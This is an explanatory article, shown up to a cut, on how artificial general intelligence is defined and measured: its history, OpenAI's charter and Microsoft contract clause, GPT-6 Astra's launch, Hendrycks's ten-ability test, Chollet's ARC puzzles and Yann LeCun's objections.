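# Artificial general intelligence: how it is defined, whether it is dangerous, and what Yann LeCun argues

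## What AGI means and why a threshold is drawn

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence with broad ability rather than skill at a single task. Most people who use the term require ability at or above the human level, but they disagree about which abilities count, which humans to compare against, and whether any existing system qualifies. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on the company's new model GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Yann LeCun, whose early research helped make such models possible, argues that general intelligence does not exist, even in humans.

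No test of Astra could settle that disagreement by itself, because Brockman and LeCun could agree on every task the model can and cannot do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. The term still matters because investors, forecasters and people who fear human extinction all use it to mark the point at which something important happens.

Astra is a large language model, a kind of system that did not exist when the term AGI first appeared. A large language model is a neural network (a program that learns by adjusting a very large set of numbers). Its developers train it mainly to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train it further to follow instructions and reason.

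### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races. Most of it concerns molecular manufacturing, a hypothetical technology in which tiny machines could build weapons and copies of themselves. Late in the paper, Gubrud defines AGI as systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could replace a human mind in nearly any phase of industrial or military work. His examples include running a mine, flying an airplane and planning a battle. The definition does not require such systems to be conscious.

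He cared about how they would affect the balance of power. He argued that human beings had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War because they get tired, go home, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars. An automated war machine would not have these limits. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," he wrote, because a machine that reasons like a person would also have instant access to databases, never need a break, and not need twenty years of schooling for each new copy.

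Few people noticed Gubrud's paper, and the term spread a few years later from a second, independent source. According to Ben Goertzel's account in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on approaches to powerful, broadly capable AI, and their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred, seemed needlessly insulting because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues,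 2026), which Legg co-wrote, puts the coinage in 2001.

The people who took up the name "AGI" wanted to revive the old ambition of building real thinking machines. In the 1990s AI was in one of its periodic slumps, and most of the field had settled for programs that did one thing well. Researchers who talked about the older goal risked their reputations. "People thought you were a nutcase," Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

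The definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which Burnell and colleagues quote, reflects this. It says that AGI systems have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learn to solve problems that they did not know about when they were built. It does not mention humans, whereas Gubrud's definition depends on whether a machine could take over a person's job.

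Goertzel still thinks of it that way. "The human level is an arbitrary point," he told Musser, and he and the other pioneers fully expected machines to go past it. But Chace reports in *Never work with children or animals … or humans* that Goertzel agrees the human level is an important yardstick for economists and sociologists, if not for mathematicians like himself. That seems right, because a machine that matches a typical accountant may affect accountants a great deal even if nothing special changes inside the machine at that point.

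### Breadth, skill and learning

Much confusion about AGI comes from conflating how many kinds of task a system can handle with how well it handles them. Musser uses two examples to show that generality and level of intelligence are independent. A pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than any human but can do nothing else. The first large language models could attempt a summary, a poem, a translation or a piece of code, but did most of these badly.

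*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) classifies AI systems by the same distinction. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with humans on a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance. The performance scale runs from "Emerging" (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human) through "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults) and "Expert" (at least the 90th) up to "Superhuman", and each level is split into a narrow and a general column. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is near the top of the narrow column, while the 2023 version of ChatGPT is near the bottom of the general one.

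The two columns are a simplification, because breadth also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a critique of Morris and colleagues by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who object to the either-or choice and propose five levels of generality instead. Performance ratings also depend on which humans a system is compared with. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, while Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, would compare machines with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. The median adult cannot draft contracts, so a system that drafts them better than the median adult has achieved far less than one that beats the median contract lawyer. Two systems called "human-level" can therefore differ widely in ability, even if both were compared with a median.

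Definitions of AGI also differ on whether to judge a system by what it can do today or by what it can learn to do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, sorts definitions partly along this line. Legg usually defines AGI by current ability, as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris and colleagues quote a definition based on learning, from the roboticist Murray Shanahan: an AI built for no particular job that could pick up as wide a variety of skills as a person can.

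Most 16-year-olds cannot drive, but LeCun often points out that a 17-year-old can learn in about 20 hours of practice. A definition of AGI based on learning gives credit for that speed. A machine trained on millions of hours of recordings might drive well, and so pass a test of what it can do, while showing little talent for learning. Goldfeder and colleagues favor a learning definition partly because it offers something definite to measure, how fast a system picks up a new task, whereas a test of doing needs an endless list of tasks. Their argument is fair as a guide to research goals, but it is less persuasive for someone who wants to know whether a system can replace a workforce or attack a power grid next month, because that depends on what the system can already do.

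Whether GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, counts as AGI depends on the definition, even among people who agree about what it could do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University wrote that year that the leading language models already were AGI, because they could do an open-ended range of things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Morris and colleagues agreed that the same generation of models had this breadth, but found them competent only at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, and not at mathematics or factual accuracy. They therefore rated the models "Emerging AGI", one level below the "Competent AGI" that they thought best matched what most people had meant by the term. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) required the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, a standard that neither GPT-4 nor its successor GPT-5 met.

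The disagreement has continued as models have improved. Brockman told reporters that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI. Joscha Bach, another of the researchers who championed the term early on, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power on the simplest query. Higher scores cannot resolve Bach's objection, because it concerns how much data and computing power a system needs to learn and think, not the quality of its results.

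### What the line is for

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) see no need to fix exactly where AGI begins, because they treat intelligence as a continuum. They borrow a measure from Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who score an agent by its average performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" loosely, for a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks, and expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of them.

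Superintelligence is a second, much higher threshold. The term usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold higher, at a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. Musser reports that many people now say "AGI" when they mean something like this, which is another reason to check which definition a writer is using.

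Forecasters need a threshold because a trend alone does not give a date. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing hardware gets about 1.5 times cheaper per unit of computation, spending on it grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much from each unit. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". To say that AGI will arrive in 2030, a forecaster must also choose what level of ability counts as AGI and know how computing power turns into ability, which is the harder part. Two forecasters who choose different levels may give dates years apart without disagreeing about the technology.

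A contract that refers to AGI needs a threshold that someone can check. For years, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, gave a declaration of AGI legal consequences. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, observe that such a clause changes each company's incentives even when the technology stays the same, and may reward delay or vagueness about what a system can do. A definition that is adequate for academic discussion can fail badly in a contract, because each side stands to gain or lose money depending on whether a system counts as AGI.

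The use of AGI as a warning line goes back to Gubrud. Today the fear is often of existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of this fear concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. People who worry about this expect a misaligned system to become far more dangerous once it can outwit humans across many domains, gather resources or improve itself, and they use AGI as a rough name for that stage. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI, separates a weak form, which performs tasks at about the average human level, from a full form, which autonomously does roughly all human intellectual work at expert level or better. The distinction matters because a warning has to come before the danger to be useful.

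A single AGI threshold may also be a poor way to judge danger. Morris and colleagues point out that the order in which a system acquires skills could matter for safety, and give the example of strong chemical engineering arriving before strong ethical reasoning. Such a system could be dangerous while still failing most definitions of AGI. OpenAI's handling of Astra fits this point better than its president's remark does. The company left users to decide whether the model was AGI, but it had a written threshold for hacking ability, judged that Astra could reach the "critical" level, and slowed the release to add safety testing.

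### Yann LeCun's three claims

LeCun has argued against nearly everyone in this dispute. He made his name with convolutional neural networks, which scan an image with the same small filters at every position, so they can recognize a pattern anywhere in the image after learning it in one place. In 1989 he demonstrated one that read handwritten digits. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom now warn of dangers that he dismisses. For years he was both chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook, and a professor at New York University. He then left Meta to found AMI Labs, named for "advanced machine intelligence", the term he had used there instead of AGI.

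He makes three claims that often travel together and need separate tests.

- **The concept of AGI is confused.** "I hate that term," he told an audience at Columbia University, as Currin (2024), in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, reported. This is a claim about ideas, and argument can test it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a guest on Science Friday, also called the term ill-defined, so the complaint is not his alone.
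- **Language models will not reach human level.** In a May 2025 interview that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, he said that "just scaling up" such models would never get there. Brockman has said the opposite, telling Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the text model "is going to go to AGI". Here the evidence is what the models do, though the word "just" leaves room to argue over which later improvements count as scaling.
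- **Advanced AI will not threaten humanity.** At Columbia he named control of AI by a handful of companies as the main risk.

Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others. A person who thinks the term AGI is useless may still be terrified of what language models are becoming. LeCun thinks human-level machines are possible and worth building, and his lack of alarm rests at least partly on how he would build them. In the Paris talk that Language Log quotes, he called for systems that are controllable and safe by design, and contrasted them with language models, which developers try to make safe by fine-tuning (further training after the main run). If he is wrong about how far language models can go, the first human-level machines may be language models, whose safety he doubts.

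## OpenAI's definition in its charter, its contract and its claims

OpenAI's charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For years, the company's agreement with Microsoft attached legal consequences to reaching AGI, which required a much more exact test than the charter provides.

### The charter's wording

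The charter's definition is about results. A machine could meet it without being conscious, and arguably without being general, since the plural "systems" would allow a collection of separate programs that each did one trade well. (LeCun has his own objections to it.)

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the Australian technology magazine Information Age that the phrase "economically valuable work" contains a value judgment, because what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The same machine could then be AGI in one economy and not in another. If "most" means most of the money paid for work, a machine's share could also shrink as it improved, because work it does almost for free may soon command a low price.

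"Most" presumably means more than half, but the charter does not specify how to count work. Suppose a system outperforms people at 60 percent of the tasks in every occupation, and a person still has to do the rest. The system meets the definition if work is counted by tasks, but not if it is counted by occupations, because it could not take over any of them completely. The charter's wording allows both readings, which have very different implications for anyone with a job.

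The charter does not say which humans it means either. For paid work, the natural comparison is the person an employer would otherwise hire. "Outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost. Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster. By that account, it outperforms him in speed but not in quality. "Highly autonomous" is also unclear, because a system may be able to work alone while its owners insist on checking each step.

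The definition still has some use. It describes something people care about, and it clearly excludes a chess program and includes a system that ran nearly every business better than its present staff. But it is hard to apply to the wide range of systems in between.

OpenAI has blurred the matter by using a second definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work. Journalists have added other variants. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, recalled OpenAI's definition as a system that does *all* economically valuable work *as well as* humans or better. Requiring all such work makes the test much harder, while allowing the system to merely match humans makes it easier.

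In the charter, OpenAI also commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Applying this commitment requires someone to judge both what counts as AGI and how close a rival is to building it. The charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements.

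### What the Microsoft agreement made depend on AGI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, the announcement said that OpenAI intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) traces the wording from that announcement through later ones in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under the AGI clause in the companies' contract, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI arrived. That fits the charter, in which OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power".

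According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, OpenAI's board at first determined whether the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft could have lost access as soon as OpenAI declared that it had. OpenAI had a large stake in this decision, and the arrangement did not settle the grounds for making it. The board had only the charter's definition to go by, and the word "most" in that definition is vague enough that the board could have defended almost any answer.

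A second test is known only from reporting. In December 2024 the news site The Information described documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, as quoted by Willison, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion, the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

The profit threshold makes sense as protection for an investor, because Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay the early backers everything they were due. But it is a strange test of intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from a product that does one thing well, while a laboratory that gave away a human-level system would never reach the threshold. The reported wording also depended on whether the systems had the *ability* to generate the profits,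 so the two companies could have ended up disputing a forecast of future sales.

The next version is public. OpenAI (2025) announced on October 28, 2025 that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI that OpenAI made. Several things depended on the verdict or on AGI itself:

- OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its cloud service Azure would remain the only one offering OpenAI's models to developers, until AGI.
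- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft's rights to the models and products themselves no longer depended on whether AGI had been reached. They ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI. This removed Microsoft's worst risk, that a declaration of AGI would suddenly end its access to them.

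The panel was an improvement on letting OpenAI's board decide. OpenAI had reason to declare AGI early, since verification would free it from payments and exclusivity. Microsoft had reason to want a strict panel, though its stake of roughly 27 percent in OpenAI also gave it an interest in the company's success. But the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration, and the announcement did not identify its members or the standard they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement, which Willison quotes, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same. A contractual definition therefore existed, but the companies did not give it in the statement or say whether it still included the reported profit figure.

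Two months later the companies stopped relying on a definition of AGI. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on April 27, its revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032 but loses exclusivity, and OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft published matching terms, and neither company's list includes the percentage or the size of the cap. A news report, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, put the revenue share at 20 percent.

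The published terms contain no explicit statement that the AGI clause has ended. Willison inferred this from the phrase about technology progress, which the news report more cautiously called an "apparent reference" to the clause. The list also omits the research methods that Microsoft was to have until AGI or 2030. The inference still looks right, because Brockman said in September that the term AGI no longer had a contractual trigger attached.

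OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the clause with a set of dates and a sum of money, which an accountant can check. They had more reason than almost anyone to make a definition of AGI work, and good lawyers to help, but they chose to do without one. That is decent evidence that the term is a poor basis for a contract, though it could still be important when machines reach human level.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

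OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, a little over four months after the new terms. Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). He told Forlini and other reporters that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces. He emphasized Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does, filling out forms and navigating spreadsheets and web pages, often at superhuman speed.

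When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that no contractual trigger remained and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account in The New Stack that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He had already called it a "gray, fuzzy thing". So this was the company president's personal opinion. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post, calls the model the world's most intelligent and aligned but does not call it AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, with revenue and exclusive rights at stake. By September 2026, Brockman could make claims about AGI without consequences under the contract, which is a reason to give his remark less weight.

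Shortly before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on the Sources podcast that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term" and very poorly defined, Information Age reported. He said that a declaration would have no significance, and that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) noted that Altman had been eager to call AGI imminent early in 2025 but by that August already considered the term not useful. Yet OpenAI's charter still states the company's mission in terms of AGI.

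Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, accepted Altman's description of the term but doubted that OpenAI considered it so irrelevant, because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was then worth more than $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public. Jensen Huang, who also had a stake because his company Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, wrote that AGI had arrived. These motives are a reason to disregard the announcement as evidence, but not to think it false. Whether it is true depends on what Astra can do.

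### How much paid work Astra can do

Walsh was also confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may well be right, but the charter does not require a system to match every human ability, and a system that fails a child's puzzle could still outperform people at most paid work.

OpenAI's own tables give some idea of how Astra does at tasks that resemble jobs.

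| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 41.4% | 18.1% |
| Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use, with partial credit) | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| OpenAI's internal database migration tasks | 63.9% | 42.7% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 50.0% | 47.4% |
| OpenAI's internal data science tasks | 40.9% | 30.5% |

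These numbers are not shares of the economy, so they don't show that Astra is close to "most" in OpenAI's definition. People who build benchmarks want tasks hard enough to tell one model from another, so a score of 41 percent may understate how much ordinary office work a model can do. They also want tasks that have a clear beginning and end and that someone can grade, which leaves out much of the work people do in a week.

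The tables also compare Astra only with other AI models. Without a human score, Astra's 41.4 percent doesn't show whether it can "outperform humans", because skilled staff with the same time and tools might score 30 percent or 95 percent.

OpenAI has its own benchmark, GDPval, that is closer to its definition of AGI because it measures economically valuable real-world work. TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials did not include a GDPval score. This does not mean the score was low, but the omission is awkward because Brockman used the launch to announce the AGI era. A GDPval score would have been more relevant to the charter than the perfect hacking result OpenAI published.

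The early reports from users are mixed. In a testimonial that OpenAI chose for the launch post, Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, said that Astra approaches legal work as a discerning lawyer does, by separating documents from established records and pointing out unsupported assumptions. Goertzel gets more done with Astra but told Musser that it lacks a creative spark. Most paid work does not require much of one, so his criticism may matter less under the charter's definition of AGI than under his own.

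OpenAI says Astra fills routine gaps with sensible assumptions and continues if the user does not answer a question, but waits for the user on consequential decisions. Separate safety checks can pause a task for human review or stop it. Some of this restraint is deliberate, so it is weak evidence of what Astra could do if left alone, and the product customers received in September was less autonomous than the underlying model might be.

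Astra can lay out a circuit board in design software, but it cannot wire a house or lift a patient out of bed, and the charter makes no exception for physical labor. If "most economically valuable work" includes such jobs, a system that only operates software can qualify only if computer work makes up more than half of the total and the system is better than people at nearly all of it. OpenAI's launch results do not come close to showing this. If the phrase means only work done at a computer, the claim is much more plausible, but the published scores do not settle it. To settle it, someone would have to sample real jobs, weight them by what people pay for them, and have both Astra and the usual workers do them.

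Any such verdict would soon be out of date. Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench, and OpenAI has kept setting itself new goals. On October 28, 2025, the day the companies announced the expert panel, Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 and to define what that means "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI" (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*). heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that the principles Altman published in April 2026 emphasize AGI less than the charter does, though OpenAI's *Our principles* still mentions working with "other AGI efforts". In late September, Altman said that the company had reached an earlier stage on the way to the automated researcher, an AI research intern (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

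A goal defined by one job is easier to check than one that covers most of the economy, at least if outsiders can see the work. Altman does not always aim to be that precise. On December 2, Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reported his prediction that OpenAI's upcoming generation of models will be more intelligent than anything else known to exist.

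## Measuring AGI by human test scores and by speed of learning

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its ability to do paid work. Two other approaches try to measure a machine's intelligence directly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and 32 co-authors give AI systems tests like the ones psychologists give people. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, looks at how efficiently a system learns things that nobody prepared it for.

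### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks and his co-authors in October 2025, uses the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of a century of factor analysis. Psychologists give many different tests to many people, use this statistical method to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and treat each group as a sign of one underlying ability. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities beneath it, and dozens of narrow abilities beneath those. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

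Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each a weight of 10 percent, and adapted human test questions for machines. They count a system that scores a total of 100 percent as AGI.

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
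| Mathematics | Solving problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed dates and direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list, then reversing the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
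| Visual processing | Telling which shape is a rotated copy of another | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Telling whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Each of the ten scores also combines results that can differ widely. In working memory, for example, GPT-5 got full marks for text, none for sound, and one point out of four for images.

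A chatbot can refer back to an earlier conversation and still score zero for long-term memory storage. Developers normally freeze a model's internal numbers once training ends, so the model does not learn from its users as a new employee learns from colleagues. Instead, the software around it can add old text to its input, and modern models can consider very long texts at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness. They argue that it takes a lot of computation and breaks down on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. People keep diaries without being marked down for it, but a person who needed one to recall anything that happened before this morning would be badly impaired.

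The definition leaves out physical skill because it is meant to measure only the mind. It also leaves out economic value, because a product can earn billions without being intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues give the iPhone as an example. They use a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. That is closer to what OpenAI's charter describes. A model could score 100 percent on the ten abilities and still lack the specialized knowledge for most jobs, since the test covers only what well-educated people commonly have.

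In people, the ten abilities tend to rise and fall together, which is why an hour of testing can predict so much about a person. This makes it difficult to use a theory of human abilities on machines, whose abilities can be much more uneven. GPT-5 has perfect marks in mathematics but cannot remember the previous day's conversations, so a high score in mathematics doesn't imply the same about a language model's other abilities as it does about a person's. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing every ability separately, but a score of 57 percent still shouldn't be read as describing an adult of slightly below-average intelligence.

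They also describe tasks and give examples instead of fixing a set of questions, and they let anyone grade a model with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers, but two careful graders may disagree by several points.

The website for *A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for 2026 models such as GPT-6 Astra. Newer models would probably earn some of the points GPT-5 missed. Two of the three points it lost in reasoning were for induction, which means working out a rule from examples, and newer models are very good at puzzles of that kind. The gap in memory storage matters more, because Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expected ordinary engineering to fill every gap except that one, which they thought would take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024.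 Adam Khoja, who also co-wrote the definition, gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

LeCun expects less from ordinary engineering. According to Khoja and Hiscott, he thinks an intuitive grasp of the physical world may need more fundamental advances. When they wrote, the best models did only slightly better than chance on a Meta test that asks whether the events in a video are physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott thought general progress would raise those scores too.

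### When one score is zero

GPT-5's total of 57 percent is the arithmetic mean of its scores for ten abilities. As fractions of full marks, the scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 5.7. In this kind of average, strength in any ability can make up for weakness in any other, so GPT-5's perfect marks in mathematics offset its zero in memory storage.

A geometric mean penalizes low scores much more. It multiplies the ten fractions and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's single zero makes the whole result zero, the same as GPT-4's. If OpenAI then raised GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 3 points and changed nothing else, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60 percent, and the geometric mean from 0 to 54 percent. The geometric mean is therefore not much use for tracking progress, because it would show no gain over the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and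 then a large one from just three points.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on a family of averages:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores lower the result more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which the weakest scores dominate. Fourati calculates M(p) at closely spaced points from −1 to 1 and averages the results instead of choosing a single value of p. This amounts to dividing the area under the curve of M(p) by the width of the interval.

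This gives 24 percent for GPT-5 and 7 percent for GPT-4. GPT-5 scores 58 percent at p = 1 (Fourati used a total one point higher than the published 57), 50 percent at p = 0.5, 16 percent at p = 0, and almost zero at p = −0.5 and below.

The geometric mean of scores that include a zero is zero, but Fourati gets 16 percent because he replaces every zero with 0.000001. Without a replacement, the formula would fail for negative values of p. The number chosen matters a great deal at p = 0, where using 0.01 instead would give about 39 percent, even though GPT-5's memory would be no better. The overall figure changes much less. Fourati's procedure gives about 23 percent with the ten published scores, and about 22 percent if the zero is left as a true zero.

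A hypothetical system with perfect scores in nine abilities and a zero in the tenth would get 90 percent by the arithmetic mean and about 38 percent by Fourati's method. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same example to warn about their own total. They write that a system with 90 percent overall and a zero for memory storage would be impaired by a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. The two papers therefore differ less than the gap between 57 and 24 percent suggests.

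No formula can settle whether a strength offsets a gap, because the effect of a gap depends on the task. A blind historian would score zero for visual processing, so a geometric mean would absurdly put her general intelligence at zero, even though she can listen to her sources. Henry Molaison, an American who could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests but needed care for the rest of his life. No talent for mathematics would have let him do a job in which he had to remember yesterday's decisions. Someone deciding what to use a model for will therefore learn more from the ten scores than from any average of them.

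Fourati's one piece of outside evidence for the lower figure is that GPT-5's 24 percent was close to the scores of two versions of the model on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. Those scores were about 18 and 10 percent. This was weak evidence, because the numbers could easily be close by chance, and it is weaker now that the leading models score above 90 percent on the same test. A system that scores zero for memory storage cannot get far above 38 percent by Fourati's method, so either the 2026 models can store long-term memories or the two measures no longer give similar scores.

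### Chollet's definition of intelligence

ARC-AGI-2 is a successor to a set of puzzles that Chollet published in 2019 with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough training data or hand-written rules. A program can become superb at chess this way and remain unable to do anything else. Chollet proposed instead to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills.

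His puzzles use small grids of colored squares. Vakde explains in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from pairs of input and output grids. In a simple puzzle of this kind, each input grid might show several gray shapes on a black background and one colored dot in a corner. In the matching output grid, the largest shape takes the dot's color. The dot is red in the first pair, green in the second and yellow in the third. The solver then gets a new input grid with a blue dot and has to draw the output.

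Most people would find this easy, but they would be using knowledge that the three pairs do not contain. They already know that touching squares of the same color form an object, and that objects vary in size. Chollet calls such knowledge *priors*. He tried to restrict the puzzles to priors that people have from early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so that neither schooling nor culture would give anyone an advantage.

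The three pairs are the solver's *experience*. *Generalization difficulty* is how far the test goes beyond those pairs. The test has a blue dot, which none of the examples have, so a solver that has learned only what to do with red, green and yellow will fail, while one that has grasped the role of the dot will succeed.

Leaving out the details, Chollet's measure for a task is a ratio:

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

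He averages this over many tasks and gives more weight to the tasks and skill levels that the tester values more. By his definition, a system is intelligent if it can handle very unfamiliar situations with little initial knowledge and few examples. He defines all three quantities by the length of computer programs. Generalization difficulty, for instance, compares the shortest program that solves the test with the shortest program that solves the examples. It is the share of the first program that the second does not already supply. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the full ratio, and the puzzles serve as a practical substitute.

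The ratio also helps in assessing LeCun's favorite example, the 17-year-old who learns to drive in about 20 hours. The teenager has spent 17 years watching things move before the first lesson, and those years belong in the denominator, whether as priors or as experience. When a language model solves a puzzle from three examples, its earlier training on a large part of the internet belongs there too. The teenager probably still learns far more efficiently than a machine that needs millions of hours, but the comparison should include those 17 years as well as the 20 hours. The goal LeCun proposes in place of AGI, superhuman adaptable intelligence, also rests on speed of learning.

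### Three versions of ARC and how models do on them

Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs the tests and awards prizes for open-source solutions. It now has three versions in use:

- **ARC-AGI-1** is the original kind of puzzle. For five years, larger language models made little headway on it. Scores rose once developers taught models to reason at length before answering.
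- **ARC-AGI-2**, from 2025, keeps the format but has harder puzzles, in which several rules may interact.
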